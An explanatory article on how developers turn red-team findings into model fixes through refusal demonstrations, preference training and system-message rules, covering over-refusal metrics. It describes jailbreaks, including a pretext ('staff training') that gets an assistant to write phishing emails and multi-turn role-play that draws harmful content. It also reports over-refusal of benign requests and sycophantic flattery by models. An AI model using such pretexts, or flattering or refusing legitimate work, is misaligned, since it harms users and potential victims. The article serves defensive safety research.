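# Turning red-team findings into model fixes: refusal examples in training data, preference training and system-message rules

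## Red-team findings and the places where a fix can go

Red teaming means probing a model for inputs that make it behave badly. With a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, bad behaviour can mean help with a fraud, hateful text, leaked private data or a careless answer to someone in distress. The people who find a failure are often not the people who repair it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that at Microsoft the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the remedies. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teaming in organisations, found that development is typically complete before testing begins, so a finding may force a costly new round of work.

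The fix may be further training, a new instruction in the system message, which the model receives before each conversation, or a change elsewhere in the product. Any of these can stop the bad behaviour but cause other problems, most obviously when the model starts refusing legitimate requests.

### What a finding contains

A finding is a record of one failure from red teaming, made up of the input, the response and the reason the response counts as a failure. Records used in practice contain more detail. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), which presents an automated testing platform, lists a severity grade, a score between 0 and 1 for how fully the model complied with the request, the method of attack and a link to the full conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues break a finding into the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques they use, the weakness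 in the system and the resulting impact. The actor need not intend harm. In one Microsoft operation, the testers played users in distress and recorded poor safety training as the weakness and possible damage to the user's mental health as the impact.

Whoever repairs a failure has to reproduce it first. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that to repair a flaw effectively, they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the location. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most of the twelve systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text. The access channel matters because each channel may add different instructions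 before the conversation, so the same model can fail in one product and not in another.

A response counts as a failure only if it violates some policy, written or not. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that the policy should be explicit, and that testing against clear product safety specifications should come before testing against abstract ethical principles.

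In an invented example, an office assistant refuses to write a phishing email, a fraudulent message that tricks its recipient into giving away a password or money, when a user asks for one directly. It writes the email when a user says it is for staff training. Some companies do send their staff mock phishing emails, so the explanation could be true. The response is still a failure because the assistant cannot check the explanation, the text would work just as well on real victims, and the operator's policy forbids usable phishing emails for any stated purpose.

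The example also needs a benign counterpart, meaning a request that resembles the harmful one in wording or form but that the model should answer. Here, the counterpart asks for an honest staff notice on how to recognise phishing. Both requests mention phishing and staff and are about training people, but only the harmful one asks for a message that would deceive its reader.

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a model's output varies from run to run, so testers cannot tell from one bad response how often the prompt works. Testers also cannot tell from a single transcript why the prompt worked or which other prompts would. In the phishing case, the assistant may comply every time or one time in thirty, and the deciding feature may be the stated purpose, the workplace tone or something in the wording that nobody has noticed. A fix aimed at the wrong feature can block that one request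 without changing how the model responds to similar ones.

### Weights and system messages

A chat model continues a text one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model uses its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one and adds it to the text.

A chat model also continues a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* explains that software turns the list of messages into this sequence, with special markers to show where each message begins and whose it is. The system message, which usually comes first, is text from the developer or operator that directs how the model should act. The user's message follows, and then, for most models, a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that last marker, the model may continue the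 user's message instead of replying to it. The markers are conventions that a model learns in training. Hugging Face shows two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, that use different markers, and either would perform much worse with the wrong ones.

So a system message has no private line into the model. It sits in the same sequence as the user's words, and it outranks them only because developers train models to treat it that way. (Names differ between companies: in the format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, the text that most people call the system prompt goes into a "developer message".)

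In symbols, let s be the system message, u the user's message, y the response and θ the weights. The model's behaviour is then a probability distribution over responses:

P_θ(y | s, u) = P_θ(y₁ | s, u) × P_θ(y₂ | s, u, y₁) × …

with one factor for each token of the response. A repair can change θ or it can change s.

Changing θ requires more training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given responses token by token, which raises each factor in the product for the response the developers want. For a safety fix, the training data consists mostly of refusal demonstrations, which pair a request the model should not fulfil with the response it should give. Preference training uses judgements about which of several responses is better, either through a reward model (a second model that scores responses) and reinforcement learning, or directly on ranked pairs. In context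 distillation, developers generate responses with a written instruction in the context, then train the model on those responses with the instruction removed.

Changing s means writing a policy rule, which is a general instruction about what to refuse or how to respond, not an example of a refusal or response. For the office assistant, the rule might be "Do not write messages designed to deceive their recipient, whatever the stated purpose."

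Some findings don't call for a change to the model's training or its system message. In one Microsoft case, the fault was in an outdated video component, which the developers updated and isolated. A separate filter outside the model can also block requests or responses. Wang and colleagues argue that research should cover such system-level safeguards, including detecting and banning malicious users.

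Every response depends on θ, whatever s is, so a change to the weights applies to every conversation with that model, including conversations about cooking or tax. A new sentence in s applies only where an operator supplies that system message. Anthropic addresses conversations about suicide and self-harm in both places. It includes guidance on them in the system prompt of Claude.ai, its own chat product, and also trains the model through reinforcement learning. A business that builds on the same model gets the trained behaviour, but it writes its own system message and may leave the guidance out.

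A change to a model's weights can affect its behaviour outside the context the change was meant for. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models used goblins and gremlins in metaphors increasingly often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had its own system prompt and a reward that happened to favour such metaphors. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions rose there during training, they rose by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without the prompt.

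GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against the creatures to the developer prompt of Codex, its coding tool. It also published a command for launching Codex without that instruction. The case is good evidence that training a behaviour under one system message does not confine it to that message, although a fondness for goblins is not a safety failure and refusals may spread differently.

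System messages are also faster to change than weights. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that staff changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the effect, then began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took around 24 hours. Training a fix takes longer than restoring existing weights, because it requires data, a training run and fresh tests.

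### Two error rates and what lies behind them

A fix can leave the model behaving badly on harmful requests or make it too cautious on benign ones, so a test needs to measure both. The failure rate is the share of harmful test requests on which the model still behaves badly. When the requests are attacks, testers call this the attack success rate. The over-refusal rate is the share of benign requests that the model wrongly refuses or hedges on. The failure rate isn't enough on its own because a model that refuses everything has a failure rate of zero.

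Suppose the makers of the office assistant test it on 100 harmful phishing-type requests and 100 benign counterparts, and that every response is either a plain refusal or full compliance. Before any fix, the model refuses 60 of the harmful requests and 5 of the benign ones. The makers try two fixes, and both raise harmful-request refusals to 90. Fix A also raises benign-request refusals to 24, while fix B leaves them at 5. The failure rate on harmful requests falls from 40% to 10% with either fix.

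Fix B is obviously better here, but real results are seldom so tidy, and a gain on one rate usually comes with some loss on the other. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, offers a way to pull the two apart. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and FA (for "false alarm") the share of benign requests that it refuses. Then

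d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a share into a number of standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. The quantity d' is discriminability, or how well the refusals separate harmful from benign requests. The refusal criterion c measures how readily the model refuses at all, and a lower value means more refusals of both kinds.

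The formulas assume that each request gets a score for how harmful it looks, and that the model refuses when the score exceeds a threshold c. The scores of benign requests are normally distributed around −d'/2 and those of harmful requests around +d'/2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The share of harmful requests above the threshold is H = Φ(d'/2 − c), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and the share of benign requests above it is FA = Φ(−d'/2 − c). Applying z to both gives z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(FA) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting the second from the first gives d', and adding them gives −2c.

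For the office assistant before the fix, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64, which gives a d' of about 1.90 and a c of about 0.70.

| | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Fix A | 0.90 | 0.24 | 1.99 | −0.29 |
| Fix B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.93 | 0.18 |

Fix A mostly made the model refuse more. If the only change had been a threshold low enough for the model to refuse 90% of the harmful requests, it would have refused about 27% of the benign ones. With Fix A, it refused 24%, and with 100 requests of each kind the difference could easily be due to chance. A model that had learned to refuse most requests containing the word "phishing" might produce similar results. Fix B raised d' by about one standard deviation, so the model tells harmful and benign requests apart better, and it also lowered c somewhat.

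When a model refuses all or none of the requests in a group, z is infinite. Gupta and Tanwisuth avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests, so that 100 refusals out of 100 count as 100.5/101 and z is about 2.58. d' also depends on which requests the testers chose and how hard they are, so a d' from one test set is a poor guide to d' on another. It describes only refusals, not whether the model can recognise harm. If the office assistant answers the staff-training request by offering the honest notice instead of the phishing email, that is a good response, but the calculation counts it as a non-refusal, just like full compliance. Outside simple examples, the failure rate is therefore not simply 1 − H.

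### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

The standard early account of the whole job, from finding to repair and back, is Microsoft's work on Phi-3, a series of small language models that it released in April 2024. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, call the method a "break-fix" cycle, and researchers have since automated parts of such loops. It has five stages:

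1. The developers assemble safety data. They took public datasets, regenerated some of the responses with GPT-4, and wrote new examples against the specific risks that the red team had reported.
2. They train the model on this data, mixed with ordinary preference data, first by SFT and then by direct preference optimisation, which is preference training on ranked pairs without a separate reward model.
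3. They run safety and quality benchmarks on the resulting versions and choose which to pass on.
4. An independent red team attacks those versions. Its testers played both a typical user who simply asks for harmful content and a more determined one who tries known ways round the safeguards, in single prompts and in longer conversations.
5. The developers use the benchmark results and the red team's findings to identify weaknesses, which set the agenda for the next round of data.

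After several rounds, Microsoft compared the models with and without this training on prompts that the red team had used. The share of harmful responses fell by 75% on average across harm categories, which Haider and colleagues take as a sign that the cycle works.

The 75% fall cannot show how the models would handle harmful requests that were new to the process. The red team's findings guided the choice of training data, and the result was then measured with the red team's prompts. The models may have learned to refuse the general kinds of request behind those prompts, or only requests much closer to the prompts themselves, and the fall is compatible with either. To tell which, Microsoft would have needed a held-out set of test cases, kept out of training and out of every choice made while building the fix. Adaptive attacks, designed or adjusted with the fix already in place, would be an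 even better test. The figure is no guide to everyday risk either because, as Microsoft notes, prompts crafted to elicit harmful responses inflate the percentages.

The red team's harm categories did not always match those in the preference data, so the test did not merely repeat that data. However, the red team found that role-play over several turns still drew sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech from Phi-3.5-MoE, an August 2024 successor, in all four languages it tried. Bullwinkel and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Phi-3 tests, later wrote that a mitigation may introduce new risks and that continual attack and defence may achieve more than a single round.

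The same work also gives a first indication of how often fixes make models wrongly refuse requests. XSTest is a public test with 200 unsafe prompts that most models should refuse and 250 safe prompts that they should answer, though many of these look alarming. The table gives the published refusal rates, and its last two columns apply the formulas above to those rates.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | d' | c |
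|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.750 | 0.232 | 1.41 | 0.03 |
| Phi-3-small | 0.965 | 0.264 | 2.44 | −0.59 |
| Phi-3-medium | 0.790 | 0.124 | 1.96 | 0.17 |
| Phi-2 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.48 | 2.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.040 | 0.008 | 0.66 | 2.08 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.955 | 0.216 | 2.48 | −0.45 |
| Llama-3-In 8B | 0.815 | 0.024 | 2.87 | 0.54 |

Models that refused more harmful prompts often refused more harmless ones too. Phi-3-small and Gemma refused nearly all the unsafe prompts and more than a fifth of the safe ones. Phi-2 and Mistral hardly refused anything (Phi-2's rates amount to refusing three unsafe prompts and one safe one, too few for its d' to mean much). Meta's Llama-3 model, in the bottom row, does not fit well with the trade-off that Haider and colleagues describe across all the models they tested. It refused more unsafe prompts than Phi-3-mini or Phi-3-medium but only 2.4% of the safe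 ones. A model can evidently refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones at the same time, as with fix B.

Microsoft's published results don't show whether the break-fix cycle moved Phi-3 in that direction. They include XSTest results for the finished Phi-3 models but not for the same models before the cycle, so the 75% fall has no matching figure for safe prompts. Some of the fall may come from a lower threshold, as with fix A.

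## From one failing transcript to a set of refusal demonstrations

Microsoft's break-fix cycle turned whole batches of findings into training data. A developer who starts with a single conversation in which the model misbehaved first has to work out which other requests fail for the same reason, and which similar ones the model should still answer.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes the Automated Alignment Agent (A3), a program built around language models. It takes one failing transcript, writes training and test data, and fine-tunes the model that failed, with little human involvement. Its stages are much the same as those a human team would go through, so it serves here as the main documented case. A3 doesn't decide whether a failure is worth fixing, so that decision has to be made first.

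### How serious is the finding?

Severity determines which findings a developer repairs first and how many wrong refusals it will accept in return. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for one kind of finding, the cybersecurity jailbreak. (A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards.) The scale runs from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical", and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score the jailbreak on four axes:

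- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to get from the jailbreak to a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain it

The sum gives a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for example when no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

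Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

The scale doesn't suit every finding. Fraudsters already have plenty of phishing emails to copy, so the office assistant from the running example gives them almost no new capability, and a strict assessor might rate the finding CJS-0. But the operator still has a product that writes fraudulent emails for anyone who offers a simple excuse. Capability gain is also the wrong measure for a careless answer to a user in distress, because there is no attacker. For findings like these, a developer needs to weigh the harm to users and third parties directly.

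### Finding how far the failure reaches

A3 first prompts a model to break down the failing example and describe how the request drew out the bad behaviour. This description is the first hypothesis, and each hypothesis defines a category of requests that should cause the same failure. Every later hypothesis makes at most two changes to the topic or request structure of an existing one. If the failure rate drops sharply between two neighbouring hypotheses, only one or two changes could explain it.

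For each hypothesis, A3 uses Bloom, a framework for generating behavioural tests, to write 20 harmful requests, and replaces the harmful elements to make 20 benign counterparts. Before proposing the next hypothesis, the agent reviews all the earlier ones, with sample requests and both error rates for each. Zhang and colleagues ran ten rounds for each type of failure, with five or six hypotheses per round, so a single transcript led to 50 to 60 hypotheses and 1,000 to 1,200 requests of each kind.

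Later work suggests this breadth matters. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training fixes for ten kinds of failure. The agents normally optimised each fix against three to five benchmarks with different sources and framings. When they optimised against only one benchmark, the fix did not generalise.

Developers can also look for categories without waiting for a failing transcript. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories written as plain descriptions of queries, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." They trained one model to propose categories and another to write realistic queries within them, using 1.4 million queries from public datasets. To score a category, they gave 16 of its queries to the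 model under test, used a reward model to rate how badly each response violated a given principle, and averaged the ratings.

One of their two search methods keeps a pool of the queries that drew the worst responses. A strong language model describes what these queries have in common, and the search then tries new queries that share only some of those features. This helps isolate the features responsible, which can be hard to guess. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was far more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity when questions about the future of technology were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. A team that had seen only one such transcript might have attributed the failure to the topic.

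Both methods found worse categories than random sampling in every setting tested. However, each search in the main comparison had a budget of 102,400 queries, about fifty times the number of requests A3 generates for one failure. Rahn and colleagues suggest using the categories to produce safety training data, but have not tested whether this leads to better fixes.

### Writing the responses and the benign counterparts

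Each harmful request needs a target response, and a flat refusal is not always the best one. Two of the three failures in the A3 experiments had little to do with refusing. One was sycophancy, where the model abandoned a correct answer because the user objected. The model had to learn to keep its correct answers, and the benign counterparts were conversations in which its first answer was wrong and it should accept the correction. The other was political bias. The model had to learn to present several viewpoints on political topics, and the benign counterparts were factual or apolitical questions that it should answer without hedging.

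A developer can often take the desired response from the model itself. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 5,000 adversarial prompts, sampled 64 responses to each, and used a vote of three classifiers to decide whether each response was harmful. The model never responded harmfully to 2,607 of the prompts and always did to 5. The other 2,388 drew both safe and harmful responses, so the researchers could train the model on one of its own safe responses. If a prompt always draws a harmful response, someone has to write a safe one.

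The same experiment measured the effect of adding benign counterparts. One version of the model trained only on safe responses to the hardest adversarial prompts. Another trained on the same prompts, alternating with an equal number of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Attack success rate | Refusals of benign requests that look like jailbreaks | Refusals of plain benign requests |
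|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hard prompts only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hard prompts and benign counterparts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

Without counterparts, the model refused nearly a third of ordinary requests. The same amount of training on plain benign prompts left that figure at 4.7%, so training alone did not cause the increase. Adding the counterparts reversed more than half of the increase, but the model still refused far more benign requests than it had at the start. It also raised attack success by three percentage points. Adversarial prompts chosen at random, again with counterparts, gave a 7.9% attack success rate and a 30.0% refusal rate on the jailbreak-like requests. Choosing the hardest prompts instead lowered attack success but increased refusals of those requests.

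A good benign counterpart stays close to the harmful request. In *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026), the model itself rewrites each harmful request, keeping the context but removing the harmful intent. A request to install software from an untrusted link becomes a request to open the official download page. The defence keeps the rewritten request only if the model responds to it differently than to the original. This filter suits a defence that aims to preserve existing behaviour, but in a repair it throws out benign requests that the model already refuses, which may be the ones the model most needs to learn to answer. Gupta and colleagues sampled four responses to each benign request and kept the request if the model answered at least once.

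The most closely matched pairs so far come from work on AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of steps such as reading files and sending messages. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used red teaming to generate 512 records of agents doing something unsafe, each with a benign twin. The two records are identical up to the step that breaks the rules, so the earlier steps don't reveal which one is unsafe. At that step, the twin changes a single element, such as a permission, a recipient, the source of a piece of information or the action itself. For example, an agent might send a customer's file to an authorised colleague in one record and to an outsider in the other.

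Gu and colleagues were training a separate monitor that watches the agent, so the agent's own behaviour did not change. They drew 328 of the pairs from the monitor's errors, including its false alarms, and aimed the other 184 at violations that were rare in their data. They tested the monitor on 327 pairs of safe and unsafe records from existing benchmarks, each pair sharing a task. Before training, the underlying model judged both records correctly in 36.4% of pairs and flagged both as unsafe in 55.0%, which suggests that it was reacting to the task more than to what the agent did. After the full training, it judged both correctly in 75.5% of pairs. Leaving out the red-teamed data made the monitor worse on every overall measure, but that comparison removed the unsafe records and their counterparts together, so it is unclear how much the pairing helped.

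Close pairs work only if the difference is visible to the model. A genuine password-reset email and a fake one can be identical word for word, and no amount of training will help the office assistant tell them apart. Its makers need counterparts that are legitimate on their face. They might begin with these three hypotheses (the failure counts are invented, like the rest of the example):

| Hypothesis | A harmful request | Its benign counterpart | Failures in 20 harmful requests |
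|---|---|---|---|
| A: the user claims a staff exercise (the original finding) | A fake password-reset email | An honest notice on how to recognise such emails | 12 |
| B: the user claims a manager's approval (one change from A) | The same fake email, supposedly approved | An approved notice asking staff to change passwords through the usual settings page | 11 |
| C: the user claims a staff exercise and wants a draft about an invoice polished (two changes from A) | Polishing a fake supplier's invoice | Polishing a reminder to a customer about an overdue bill | 4 |

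The assistant accepts a claim that a manager approved the request about as readily as a claim that it is for a staff exercise, so demonstrations that mention only exercises would probably not teach it to refuse when the user claims approval. It fails less often under C, either because the topic is invoices or because the user already has a draft. Testing a fourth hypothesis with only one of those changes would help show which.

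### Setting test cases aside

Developers should divide their cases before any training. A3 uses 70% for training, 20% for validation, to choose between versions of the model, and 10% for a final test. The training and validation requests come from the same hypotheses, so a good validation score shows only that the model can handle new examples of a familiar kind. For the final test, A3 holds out whole hypotheses that differ significantly from the training ones, such as the most complicated.

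*AutoRed* (2025), which describes another automated red-teaming system, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts that the system had generated. The model improved significantly on a test set from the same system, which the paper attributes to the similar style of the training and test prompts. Improvement on a test with unfamiliar hypotheses would be harder to explain that way.

A3's final test is fairly small. It covers five or six hypotheses, a tenth of the 50 to 60, with 100 to 120 harmful requests in total. If a model fails on 5 of 100 requests, its true failure rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. The uncertainty is actually larger than that, because requests from the same hypothesis resemble one another.

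The office assistant's makers have only three hypotheses, so they can't hold out exactly a tenth. They hold out all of C, which is the furthest from the original finding, and divide the 40 harmful requests from A and B into 31 for training and 9 for validation. Each benign counterpart stays in the same set as its harmful request, because splitting the pair could put a near-copy of a test request in the training data. If the makers later write training examples to correct failures on C, C is no longer held out and they will need another hypothesis for the final test.

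### Mixing in ordinary data and training

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can damage unrelated abilities because they depend on the same weights, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A3 takes two precautions against it.

One is to train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead of the full set of weights. Much of a language model consists of large matrices of numbers. LoRA leaves a matrix W as it is and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two much thinner matrices:

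W′ = W + (α/r) B A

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small, and α sets the strength of the correction. Full training of a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix would adjust 16 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 has 128,000, or 0.8% as many. The low rank restricts how training can change the matrix, but a small adapter can still do a lot of damage if the training is too aggressive or the data too narrow.

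The other precaution is to mix in a large amount of ordinary data. A3 takes general prompts from a dataset called DOLCI and pairs them with the responses that the target model gave before the fix. These examples train the model to go on answering as it did before. In simplified form, training minimises

L(θ) = −(w₀M₀ + w₁M₁ + … + wₙMₙ)

where M₀ is the average of log P_θ(y | s, u) over the ordinary examples, M₁ to Mₙ are the averages for the n training hypotheses, and the weights w add up to 1. A larger weight on one hypothesis pushes the model harder towards the desired responses there, and leaves less for everything else. A3 adjusts these weights repeatedly, along with the rank, α, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. It tried 30 combinations for each type of failure, choosing each in light of all the earlier results.

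Published results give no single best proportion of refusal examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that refusal examples making up about 5% of the data are often enough for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), safety gains shrank and over-refusal rose noticeably as the number of safety examples grew. *DataRx* (2026) reports cases in which more safety data raised the attack success rate, possibly because the examples covered too few kinds of risk and the model overfitted to them. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tried several combinations of refusals and benign counterparts and settled on 1,200 of each.

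*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model whose over-refusal nearly doubled after its refusal data was expanded to 1,539 examples. The amount of general data stayed the same, so its share of the mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Restoring that share solved most of the problem, but the model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis until it was trained on more examples of helpful answers to such requests.

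However, when the same team varied the share of general data from 10% to 60% and kept everything else fixed, over-refusal did not fall steadily as the share rose. It was 5.4% at one setting and 21.2% at another with more general data. Each setting had only one training run, so some of this variation may be chance. A developer is probably better off trying several mixes and measuring both error rates than copying a ratio from elsewhere.

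For the office assistant, the makers could generate more requests under A and B until they have 300 refusal demonstrations and 300 benign counterparts, then add 2,400 ordinary examples, for a mix of 10%, 10% and 80%. If the trained assistant refuses too many benign requests in the validation set, they can give the counterparts more weight. If it still accepts the claim that a manager approved the request, they can shift weight from A to B. They should look at C only after making these choices.

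### A3's results on two models

Zhang and colleagues tested A3 mainly on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge the responses. The failures were sycophancy, political bias and "nesting" jailbreaks, which combine several simple jailbreak techniques in one request. They aimed to get the failure rate below 5% and lose at most 1% on capability benchmarks, while keeping over-cautious responses to benign requests to a minimum.

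A3 greatly reduced the failure rate in all three areas. On the sycophancy hypotheses held out for the final test, its fine-tuned model had a failure rate of 5.3% and was over-cautious on 1.1% of benign requests, just short of the target. Zhang and colleagues also ran benchmarks that other researchers had built:

| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Original model | After the sycophancy fix | After the political-neutrality fix |
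|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 68.0% | 42.0% | – |
| Political neutrality (higher is better) | 45.7% | – | 70.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 52.9% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| GPQA | 31.5% | 33.5% | 31.2% |

The gains on the outside benchmarks are good evidence that the model learned more than the style of A3's own requests. But a sycophancy score of 42% is still high, so the fix seems to have carried over only partly. Scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which test academic knowledge and reasoning, barely changed, but their uncertainty of about 2.5 points either way is too wide to confirm that the loss stayed within 1%.

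For nesting jailbreaks, Zhang and colleagues compared A3 with a simpler, non-adaptive procedure. It generates ten times as many prompts as it needs, keeps the tenth that draw the worst responses, rewrites those responses and trains on the result. It ended with a 19% failure rate and 8.3% over-refusal on the validation data. Zhang and colleagues credit A3's advantage to its adaptive choice of hypotheses and its reweighting of the data, though the comparison can't separate the two. Oddly, the simpler procedure did better on the held-out hypotheses than on the validation data, with a failure rate of 12.7% and over-refusal of 0.9%, so those unfamiliar hypotheses were evidently not harder.

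Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was much more prone to forgetting. When the researchers trained it on a random data mix with the settings they had tuned by hand for Qwen, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12%, which is close to guessing because most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options. That mix contained 15% ordinary data. A3 avoided such a large drop by using 85% ordinary data and 15% for the fix, but the sycophancy failure rate then fell by only a little over 2 points and the over-caution rate by about 6.

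Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should include safety data in the general post-training mix instead of using it to train an already finished model. An experiment by Chen and colleagues is consistent with this advice but does not test it directly. They had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 settled on about 2,400 examples. The model trained on them scored 65% in an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

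Their main experiments, on small open models, also show how loose a capability check can be. A fix failed the check only if a score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. The best fix for each of the ten failures passed, but all ten fixes lowered the model's instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

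## What a model learns from refusal demonstrations

Refusal demonstrations show a model which requests to refuse, but many rules can fit the same examples. The rule the model learns determines which new harmful requests it refuses and which harmless ones it refuses by mistake.

### The training objective and its shortcuts

For a demonstration with system message s, request u and a response y of T tokens, SFT minimises

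L(θ) = −[log P_θ(y₁ | s, u) + log P_θ(y₂ | s, u, y₁) + … + log P_θ(y_T | s, u, y₁, …, y_{T−1})]

summed over all the demonstrations. The loss falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens of the demonstrated response.

In the formula, the prediction can depend on the request, but no term represents harm. If every refusal begins with "I'm sorry" and no ordinary response does, the model can lower the loss by using any feature that separates refused requests from the others in the training data. Harmfulness is one such feature, but a word or a topic may work just as well.

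The office assistant's 300 refusal demonstrations all concern messages to staff, and few of its 2,400 ordinary examples do. Without benign counterparts, a model that refused every request about staff messages would have almost as low a loss as one that refused only the deceptive ones. The 300 counterparts raise the loss of a model that refuses them all, because they give helpful responses to requests about staff messages. But if the word "exercise" appears only in harmful requests, the model can still use it as a cue to refuse, and may then refuse to help plan a fire exercise. The makers therefore need some counterparts that mention exercises.

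*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) argues that standardised refusals favour whichever features are easiest to learn, including formatting. Once the model can predict the refusals from such a feature, the loss is low and little training signal remains for learning what the request means. The supporting analysis uses a simplified model, so it makes this account plausible but doesn't prove that large models learn this way.

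Refusals can spread even when the model has not settled on one cue. Let r be a refusal, x a harmful request in the training data and x′ some other request. A training step of size η on x changes the log-probability of refusing x′ by approximately

η ∇log P_θ(r | x′) · ∇log P_θ(r | x)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The product is large when the two refusals depend on the same weights in the same way, which is likely if the requests resemble each other. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses a related measure of similarity, and finds that it stays fairly high between toxic prompts and prompts that only look toxic. When its researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on refusals, over-refusal appeared early in training.

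### Refusal triggers

A harmful request usually contains a lot of harmless material. A request for help creating a fake testimonial video, for example, also contains ordinary language about getting help, making a video and promoting a product. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines refusal triggers as the linguistic cues left in a harmful training request after whatever directly indicates harmful intent is removed.

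To extract the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o identify the harmless events in each request and write a version that kept those events without the harm. For example, a request about stealing documents from a locked filing cabinet became one about retrieving documents from a cabinet legally and securely. The researchers accepted the new version only if GPT-4o did not refuse it.

They then trained a version of Llama-3-8B that had already been modified to refuse very little. It refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites before training and all of them after training on harmful requests and refusals alone. Adding benign data, weighted 0.8 against 0.2 for the refusals, reduced this to 71.4%. GPT-4o also produced looser versions of the rewrites, which dropped some of the original people, objects or actions. The model trained on the mix still refused 45.4% of the loosest versions.

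In a Llama-2 model trained only on refusals, the ordinary requests that the model refused were closer to the triggers in its internal representations than the requests it answered were. This is a correlation, but together with the rewrites it is good evidence that the harmless parts of the training requests had become linked to refusal.

The proposed remedy is to pair the triggers with helpful answers and train the model on these pairs as benign counterparts. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such pairs with about 22,000 general examples from the Alpaca dataset, combining each set with the same refusals.

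| Modified Llama-3-8B | Before training | Refusals and Alpaca | Refusals and matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, SorryBench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Attack success, HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Refusals, general requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refusals, school maths (GSM-8K) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refusals, database queries (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Refusals, harmless requests that look harmful (OR-Bench Hard) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |

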